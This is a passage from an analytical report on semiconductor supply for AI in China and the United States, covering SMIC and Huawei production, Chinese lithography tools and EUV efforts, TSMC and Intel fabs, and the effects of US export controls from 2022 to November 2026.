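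Huawei's phones probably use more wafers. At the 70% yield Epoch AI assumes, forty million 137 mm² phone processors would take about 9,200 wafers a month. Huawei could therefore make more Ascend dies by making fewer phones, if it had the memory to go with them. This is consistent with memory being the tighter limit in 2026. Wafers could become the limit if Cambricon and other Chinese designers ordered many more from the same lines.

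### What mature chips contribute

SMIC's other factories mostly make mature chips, where China is already strong. SMIC says it ranks second by 2025 sales among foundries that make only other companies' designs (文, 2026, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*).

The AI boom has also raised demand for these chips. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited to AI-related orders for power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers, according to a state media report, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). An AI server needs many such parts to regulate its power supply and manage its storage. SMIC is moving capacity from phone chips to AI-supporting ones because demand from phone makers is weak, and it expects wafers to stay scarce through 2027, according to a broker's note,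 *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026).

Mature chips help Chinese AI because server makers can buy supporting parts in China and the sales help SMIC pay for new factories. Depreciation of buildings and machines accounts for about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales, so its profits depend heavily on keeping production lines full. But China could dominate the world market for mature chips and still be just as short of AI accelerators, because supporting parts such as power controllers don't do a model's arithmetic, and a plant equipped for 28 nm chips can't switch to 7 nm without new machines and a new process.

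### Chinese toolmakers

SMIC needs more immersion DUV machines to expand its 7 nm lines, and nearly all such machines come from ASML. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. ASML now supplies Chinese customers with DUV machines based on a 2015 platform, eight generations behind its newest, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026).

Chinese suppliers have done much better in other equipment. They won 35% of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Their share was above 40% in etching and deposition, but 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography, where most of the machines were for packaging or older chips. Since the end of 2025, companies adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

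| Company | Main products | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Naura | Etching, deposition, cleaning | World's fifth-largest toolmaker by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA |
| AMEC | Etching | Revenue and profit grew more than 30% in 2025 |
| SiCarrier | Etching, deposition, measurement, testing | Showed about 30 tools in March 2025 |
| SMEE | Lithography | Sells a 90 nm-class machine; no factory has used the 28 nm one it announced in 2023 |
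| Aishengna | Immersion DUV lithography | Planned about five machines for 2026 |

Strength in etching and deposition helps SMIC more than it would help TSMC, because quadruple patterning replaces exposures with those steps. But in March 2026 an SMIC co-founder and the heads of Naura and two other companies jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation.

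Aishengna is an early result of such a merger. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that the state-owned Shanghai company took in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier. A source said it has begun mass production of immersion DUV machines. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines a year, so "mass production" overstates the scale.

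The first Aishengna machines were due to go to SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong for testing. They reportedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with several. Nobody has published their speed or alignment accuracy, which are needed to judge whether multiple exposures would be affordable. SMIC had been testing an earlier Yuliangsheng machine since 2025, which the Financial Times compared with an ASML model from 2008.

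The machines also depend on foreign parts. Late deliveries of components from Japan have limited output in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The Yuliangsheng machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML, according to a Financial Times report described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so it is unclear how the lenses got into the machine. According to the same report, Huawei has funded the suppliers and persuaded chip factories to try their machines. Persuading the factories may be Huawei's most useful contribution, because a toolmaker learns about faults mainly from factories running real wafers, and a factory with a working ASML machine has little reason to test another.

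### The EUV programme

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Glass and air absorb the light, so the machine steers it with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers and built the prototype with parts from older ASML machines, according to a TrendForce summary. The prototype could generate EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the machine still had not exposed a wafer, although more than 3,000 researchers were working on the programme.

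Chinese EUV light sources are still too weak for commercial production. ASML's production machines have sources of about 600 watts, while a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts. Another group, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. A Bits&Chips headline put the power of a Chinese startup's prototype, apparently this one, at 15 watts. An exposure at 15 watts takes 40 times as long as one at 600 watts. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up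 EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). He says a Chinese DUV machine caused similar excitement a few years ago, but he has not yet heard of a factory using it in mass production.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV machines left China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips. ASML's chief executive gave the same range in 2024, so by the company's estimate China had not narrowed the gap in two years. The head of Zeiss's chip business called 15 years a reasonable estimate for a Chinese EUV machine but admitted that progress was hard to measure (권, 2026, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"*). Both companies know the technology well, but they also have a business reason to tell investors that a competitor is far away.

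Low, Turner and Dean (2026) give a more careful forecast in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written partly for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They use ASML's history in two ways. One assumes that China will take as long as the world's industry did to go from early development to commercial production. For EUV, that took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020. China would therefore reach commercial production in 2038 if it began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021.

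Their other method compares China's best machine, the Shenzhen prototype, with older ASML machines. They judged it roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's first commercial 5 nm chips.

| Milestone in China | From the industry's history | From matching machines |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese DUV machines | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
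| Large-scale 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These dates are consistent with the government's target of 2028, because making a few working chips on a laboratory machine is much easier than running a fleet of machines day and night at a profit. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019.

The forecast's obvious weakness is its reliance on one company's experience. China can skip some of ASML's mistakes, such as its early attempts to use xenon instead of tin. It can also hire former ASML staff, buy used parts and spend without waiting for a business case. The AI Futures Project regards help from increasingly capable AI as one of the largest uncertainties. But ASML could draw on suppliers that already led the world in lenses and lasers, while Chinese companies have barely begun work on the light-sensitive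 films that EUV requires. SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel is more optimistic about China. He expects it to have wholly Chinese DUV machines by 2030, as well as EUV machines that are not yet in commercial use. The number of Aishengna machines that SMIC uses for saleable wafers in 2027 will be an early test of which DUV forecast is right.

### Stacking processors instead of shrinking them

Huawei's long-term answer to the density gap is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on another. Hybrid bonding joins the two layers by pressing copper pads on one piece of silicon directly against pads on the other. The pads are much smaller than the solder bumps in HBM, so enough of them fit to split a single circuit between the layers. Some signals then travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the die, which saves time and power.

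Huawei is starting with phones. It reports that its folded 2026 Kirin processor has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 54% more than the previous one's 155 million, and that it uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. The 155 million figure is higher than the 113 million that Epoch AI gives for N+3, so Huawei and Epoch AI are probably counting differently. Huawei's 238 million therefore doesn't show that it has matched TSMC's density, which is listed as 224 million.

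The 54% gain is also per unit of footprint. A two-layer chip needs two pieces of silicon, so folding doesn't get more transistors out of a wafer. It can make each Ascend faster, but it won't increase China's total compute if wafers are the limit.

Ascend chips are due to adopt LogicFolding in 2030, with the 990. Yield is the main reason for the delay. If 70% of phone dies work, both dies in an untested pair will work 49% of the time. On the same production line, both dies would work in about 12% of pairs of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies, and in only about 1.5% of pairs of 800 mm² dies. These figures assume that the bonding never fails.

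Testing the dies first would avoid most of this loss, since the manufacturer could pair good dies with good ones. It could expect six working pairs from a hundred 800 mm² dies, instead of less than one. But Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers together before cutting them, which makes such matching impossible. Half of a circuit is also hard to test when the other half is on another wafer.

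Stacked chips are also harder to cool, because the lower layer has to shed its heat through the upper one or the package. This is a bigger problem for an Ascend, which draws hundreds of watts, than for a phone processor, which draws perhaps 10. Supplying the chip with data gets harder too, because memory connects along the edges of a die, and a second layer adds arithmetic circuits without lengthening the edges. Huawei hopes eventually to place memory directly above or below the processor, where it could connect across the whole surface.

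China has strengths in hybrid bonding. The memory maker YMTC already uses it in its storage chips, though those chips run cool and tolerate defects. Chinese companies have also been buying foreign bonding machines, most of which they can still import. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch supplier of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

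Huawei aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, matching the density of a 1.4 nm process. Even if it succeeds, it may still trail Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's stacked Feynman chip, due in 2028, would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times the density of an unfolded Ascend chip made on SMIC's N+4 process.

### American designs, Taiwanese factories

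Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Cerebras all depend on TSMC, which does most of its leading-edge work in Taiwan, where a war or blockade could stop production. TSMC's Arizona site is the main attempt to reduce the dependence on Taiwan. The site's first factory began volume production of 4 nm-class chips in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States.

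That wafer carried dies for the most advanced AI chip then on sale, but it still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Arizona also trails TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which started 2 nm production at the end of 2025. TSMC's schedule at the time had 3 nm production in Arizona beginning in 2027. The American site can therefore supply chips made on processes a generation or two behind the newest. This lag matters less for AI than it might, because Nvidia has tended to use a proven process instead of the newest one.

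Intel is the only American company making leading-edge processors in its own factories. Its 18A process, a rival to TSMC's 2 nm, entered high-volume production in Arizona in October 2025, and laptops with 18A processors went on sale in January 2026. 18A supplies power through the back of the wafer, leaving more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC's 2 nm process lacks this feature, but TSMC plans to include it in its 1.6 nm-class process.

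A new process is much less useful to the rest of the industry if it works only for its developer. Intel's first 18A products were its own laptop and server processors, not accelerators for Nvidia or Google. In October 2025 its finance chief, David Zinsner, said yields were good enough to supply those products but not yet to earn normal profit margins. An outside designer would also have to rework its chip for Intel's design rules, which would take many months, and trust a competitor with its plans. Elon Musk's planned Terafab may become another American source of advanced chips, but its first EUV machine was due in mid-2027, according to an October 2026 Bits&Chips headline.

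### New light sources in the United States

ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026. A few American startups want to change the machines' light source or replace the machines.

xLight, a Californian company, is developing a free-electron laser. This is a particle accelerator that sends electrons through a row of magnets, which make them wiggle and give off EUV light. One laser could supply 20 or more lithography machines, according to Bits&Chips' *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*. That would spare a factory the upkeep of 20 separate tin-droplet sources, but the laser would need a backup, since a breakdown could stop all the machines at once.

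The US government has promised xLight $150 million to build and demonstrate a prototype in Albany, New York, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). The company aims to use the prototype there in 2028, according to an article excerpted by the investment blog climateerinvest (2025).

Substrate, in San Francisco, wants to build complete lithography machines that use X-rays from a small accelerator, and to run its own foundry with them. When it announced itself in October 2025, it published images of test patterns with features about 12 nm wide. Those images are better evidence than xLight has offered, but printing a pattern in a film is an early step toward making chips. Substrate would still have to line up dozens of layers, print them quickly and keep defects rare. It had not shown a working chip. The AI Futures Project calls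 its approach more speculative than xLight's.

ASML is also making it harder for new light sources to compete on power. It has demonstrated a 1,000-watt version of its source and sees no further obstacle to manufacturing it, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. At that power, the speed of the wafer stage and the sensitivity of the film start to limit output, so more light would bring little benefit. xLight and its competitors would then have to win customers on running costs or reliability, which they can't prove until a machine has run in a factory for months.

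## US export controls and what they did to the pace of innovation

SMIC has no EUV machines because the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML ship one to China. Since October 2022 the United States has added its own licence requirements for finished AI chips, chipmaking tools, HBM and foundry services. In November 2026 it extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls have clearly made compute scarcer in China, but it is harder to establish whether they have slowed Chinese chip development or sped it up by giving local suppliers a protected market.

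### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and for tools used to make advanced chips in China |
| October 2023 | A wider definition of a controlled chip, and licences for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools; 140 additions to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | A presumption that advanced chips from unapproved designers are AI chips |
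| April–August 2025 | A licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, then permission to sell it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

The first rule, which BIS released on 7 October 2022, required a licence only for chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed of its restricted chips, slowed their links, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the limit on links and added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by die area in square millimetres. The H100 scores 15,832 / 814, or 19.4. The density measure covers small but efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

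Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. At that density a chip needed a licence only if its TPP reached 2,400, so the H20 was about 1% under the limit. BIS had limited arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but reads memory about 20% faster, which makes it a good chip for generating answers.

The October 2022 rule also restricted tools for making logic chips at 16 nm or below and advanced DRAM and flash memory, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own tool controls in 2023. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the US controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States can control memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea because it claims authority over foreign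 products made with American technology. BIS announced the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and they took effect on 31 December, too late to stop Chinese companies from stockpiling.

BIS issued two more rules in January 2025. The foundry rule came after it emerged that TSMC had made dies that reached Huawei through another company. It required foundries to presume that a logic chip made at 16 nm or below was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The second rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required licences for chip exports worldwide and for the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule, which left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. A year later, BIS settled one question by confirming that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced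 chips wherever it operates, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

American policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia the chip would need a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and components it couldn't sell elsewhere. In July officials said they would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the chip.

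In January 2026, the administration went further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would deny licences for better chips, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS appears to have set the limits just above it. The B300's TPP of 56,000 is still far above the limit.

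The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or use foundry capacity that American customers need. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. Buyers have to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples before export.

Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. They incur a 25% tariff on entry, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. When Trump announced the policy in December 2025, he promised the government a 25% share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects that share through the import tariff.

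### How many H200s China bought

Very few H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered both the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Most of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted in China in those six months must therefore have been other products.

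Deliveries picked up that summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Those 20,000 chips provide about 2% as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

American licences reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 H200s, but buyers had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong is the obvious place to put them, but it lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

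By November an estimated 600,000 H200 chips were being held in Hong Kong pending permission for onward shipment, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year, and the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts in use. The estimate needs confirmation, because such a stock would have cost well over $10 billion and buyers would have had to build it up within four months of Kessler's testimony.

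Beijing caused most of the delay. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Officials then urged companies not to buy the H20, and in September they told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October. When the H200 became legal to export, Beijing first blocked imports and later approved them case by case.

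Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips. In October 2026 a Chinese university agreed to pay 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each for two H200 cards, EconoTimes reports. The H200 has twice the 8-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and 20% more memory bandwidth, but the university's price was about 75% higher than Huawei's quote for the 950DT. The quoted price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, even though the chip was launched in 2024.

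Much larger sales would have changed China's position. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that exports at the full cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. It also estimates that DeepSeek would need 280,000 H200s to match Colossus 2, the giant data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, as the site stood in March. The confirmed deliveries come to 7% of that number and were split between two companies other than DeepSeek.

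### The November 2026 rule

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers compute that Chinese companies rent. BIS (2026) describes it, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the rule appeared days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. His resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

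Renting computing capacity had been a legal way around the chip controls. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling this capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. BIS has now restricted the chips used to provide it. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

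Dividing the limit by the H100's TPP gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit allows far fewer of the newer chips. Each B300 has a TPP of 56,000, so the limit is 214 chips, and three standard racks of 72 would slightly exceed it with 216.

The limit allows research and serving a modest number of users, but not training a frontier model. California's AI safety law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

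The limit applies to each data centre, or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 750 H100s in each of 20 unlinked data centres, for a total of 15,000. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, but it could run experiments or serve users, because those jobs divide into independent pieces. The limit's effect will therefore depend as much on how BIS interprets "linked" as on the number of chips allowed.

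The rule also covers later changes in use, so a Malaysian operator that bought chips to serve Japanese customers would need a licence before switching more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences. BIS also makes claims about whether past arrangements of this kind were legal, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

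The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendation systems. These systems can run on the same GPUs as language models, so BIS will have to rely on operators and customers to report honestly which one they are running.

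Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file reports, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor. The US government may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions. The rule's stated aim is to hinder companies based in "countries of concern", such as China, from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

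The third part of the rule tightens the foundry presumption of January 2025. Previously, a designer without US approval could have an advanced chip made abroad if either the foundry or a packaging company on an American list verified that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so these routes were meant for phone, car and similar chips. According to the South Korean report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (Electronic Times, 2026), BIS wanted to stop Chinese-backed shell companies in South-East Asia from splitting AI chips into parts below the limit and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan.

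Both routes are now closed to designers based or owned in China, in the other countries of concern or in the five newly restricted ones. Their only option is to apply to become approved designers. A Chinese company with a 7 nm car processor therefore faces the same presumption as one with an AI accelerator. The Chinese AI startups say they can manage with domestic suppliers, but those that still used foreign foundries will have to compete for capacity on SMIC's advanced lines. Foreign suppliers lose business too. Electronic Times expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry and the six South Korean packaging companies among the 24 on the American list.

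### Smuggling

Some restricted chips reach China despite the rules. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times put Nvidia's legal sales of the H20 that year at around a million, and each H20 has 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H100. If most of the smuggled chips were as fast as the H100, China gained about as much arithmetic speed from smuggling as from all its legal H20s. This comparison is rough because the smuggling estimate spans more than a tenfold range.

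Megaspeed could account for a large number of the chips that entered China despite US export controls. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia. But Megaspeed also rented out chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers, which was legal at the time, and investigators have not published how many chips crossed the border. Anyone who assumes the controls cut off supply completely will overstate how much Chinese companies achieved without American chips.

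### Effects on Chinese companies' research

Chinese chip research has grown since 2022 by almost every measure. The law firm Mathys & Squire counted 46,591 Chinese semiconductor patent applications in the year to March 2024, 42% more than a year earlier, while American applications rose 9% to 21,269. These counts can't isolate the effect of the export controls, because there is no comparison group of similar Chinese companies that escaped them. Chinese patent totals are also a poor measure of quality. And the counts include applications filed soon after the October 2022 rule, when much of the research behind them would have begun before it.

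The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that Chinese authors contributed to 34% of the world's papers on chip design and manufacture between 2018 and 2023, compared with 15% for American authors. China's lead was larger among the most cited papers. But most of that period came before the controls, so the count mainly shows that China already had a strong research base when the controls began.

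*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patent citations to measure how far each country's inventors in a field had stopped building on the other's work, and compared this with how companies in that field performed. In China, greater separation was associated with more patents but lower productivity and lower company valuations. This is consistent with companies spending heavily to reinvent things they used to buy. The study covers many technologies and mostly years before the October 2022 chip controls, and companies in separating fields may differ in other ways, so it can't establish what those controls did.

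China's 2010 cut in exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, allows a cleaner test. Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and Virananda (2025) compared industries that use a lot of these metals with those that use few, before and after the cut. Outside China, the heavy users increased both their innovation and their exports. Comparing industries makes it less likely that a general boom explains the result. The finding supports the view that restricting an input encourages the other side to innovate around it, but companies could respond to scarce rare earths by using less of them or opening mines elsewhere. SMIC has no other supplier of EUV machines and can't make frontier chips by cutting back on lithography.

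Sales data are better evidence of substitution than of innovation. Chinese toolmakers more than tripled their share of Chinese factories' purchases in the three years to 2025. They have done much better in etching and deposition than in lithography, where controls are tightest, which is the opposite of what one would expect if controls were the main cause of progress. Lithography is also the hardest technology to copy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of controls. It does suggest that a guaranteed customer helps a supplier much more in improving a product it can nearly make already than in developing one it can't make at all.

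The controls also changed what Chinese engineers work on. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 series by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes replacing American products with similar ones ("design-out") from developing a technology that makes the controlled product unnecessary ("design-around"). Huawei's huge SuperPoDs and SMIC's quadruple patterning compensate for weaker equipment, so a company with free access to Nvidia's chips and ASML's machines would have had little reason to invest in them. The CSIS series relies on case studies, which can document such projects but can't show how much the same engineers would have achieved with better tools.

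### Effects on American suppliers

There is good evidence that export controls cost American companies money. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva (2024) identified the dates on which BIS placed Chinese companies under export controls and used a database of supply relationships to find those companies' American suppliers. The average supplier's shares fell 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million in market value. The losses totaled $130 billion, which implies about 150 suppliers.

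The suppliers also lost profits, employees and bank lending. Many cut ties with other Chinese customers that BIS hadn't targeted, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced the lost business with customers in the United States or allied countries. The study is fairly convincing evidence that the controls caused the losses, because BIS's announcements had definite dates and the study compares affected companies with others. But it covers listings in many industries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI chip rules, and a fall in share prices measures what investors expect rather than what laboratories produce.

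Nvidia's sales in China grew after the October 2022 export controls because it kept designing chips that met the rules. Its revenue from China rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13% over the same period because sales elsewhere grew faster. Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion.

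Toolmakers also did well from sales to China. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries*, written for CSIS, Allen (2024) examined their accounts and argued that the controls hadn't caused the collapse in sales that some in the industry predicted. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the second quarter of 2024. Part of the increase came from Chinese companies buying early because they feared further controls, so sales in later years may be lower as a result. Comparing sales before and after the controls also doesn't show how much more these companies would have sold without them.

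Forecasts of damage to American research depend on the assumption that research spending falls in proportion to sales. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimated that losing the whole Chinese market would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales in the first year and, on that assumption, cut their research spending by about $14 billion, or 24%. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours open markets for technology companies.

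Nvidia spent 9.9% of its revenue on research in the year to January 2025. If it had lost all $17.1 billion of its Chinese revenue and, under the same assumption, cut research in proportion, it would have spent roughly $1.7 billion less on research. Its research budget grew by $4.2 billion that year, and its margins are high enough that it probably wouldn't have cut research at all.

The proportional assumption also works badly when chips are scarce. TSMC's advanced capacity and the world's HBM were in short supply in 2026, so Nvidia could sell other customers most of the AI chips it didn't sell to China. BIS accounted for this scarcity in its January 2026 rule by requiring exporters to certify that they won't delay American orders. The H20 was different because Nvidia had designed it for China, and the sudden licence requirement left the company with stock that had no other ready buyers.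 The $4.5 billion write-off equalled about a third of Nvidia's research budget for the previous year. Toolmakers are more exposed than Nvidia because China accounts for a larger share of their sales and fewer companies elsewhere can buy the same machines.

### Did the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls say they slow China by cutting it off from inputs that take years to replace. They can point to SMIC's lag in density, Huawei's shortage of memory and the disruption at Biren. Without the controls, Chinese designers could have used TSMC's best processes and Korean HBM, and their chips would almost certainly have been better.

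Defenders of the controls also deny that they started China's drive for self-sufficiency. Allen notes that Beijing was trying to build its own equipment industry well before 2022, and it had set up the Big Fund in 2014. The critics' best reply is that private companies behaved differently from the state. Before the controls, a Chinese factory with working American tools had little reason to risk its yield on local ones. Afterwards, testing local tools became insurance against losing access to American ones. In *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (CSIS, 2025), Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue more broadly against relying on the controls, saying that they encourage Chinese substitution and deprive American companies of revenue for research.

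American restrictions explain only part of the protected market for Chinese chips, though. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025 and H200 sales in 2026, Beijing kept most of the chips out. Nvidia had argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on its hardware and on CUDA, but that can't happen if the Chinese government limits purchases. Critics of the controls answer that three years of American restrictions taught Beijing not to rely on Nvidia. They may be right, in which case lifting the controls now can't undo their effect.

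Losing Chinese developers may also hurt Nvidia in ways not reflected in sales figures, because those developers' feedback now helps Huawei improve CANN. The harm would appear years later, perhaps as competition from Huawei in other countries, and no study can measure it yet.

The effect of selling finished chips to China would depend on how much China can produce itself. While memory limits Chinese production, each H200 sold to China adds to the country's compute and displaces little of Huawei's production, though it may lower Huawei's prices and leave it less to invest. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly concludes that, in the short term, H200 sales help Chinese AI companies make up for their lack of compute in training frontier models. If CXMT and SMIC later make enough for every Chinese buyer, imported chips would start to displace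 Chinese ones, and the case for selling them would strengthen.

Chipmaking tools differ from chips because they add to China's capacity every year they run. A smuggled or licensed GPU does a fixed amount of work and becomes outdated, but an immersion DUV machine can expose wafers for well over a decade. The case for controlling tools is therefore stronger than the case for controlling chips, provided that every country that makes the tools takes part. ABC News reports that bills in the US Senate would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. If the two countries don't, American toolmakers lose sales to foreign competitors and SMIC still gets its machines.

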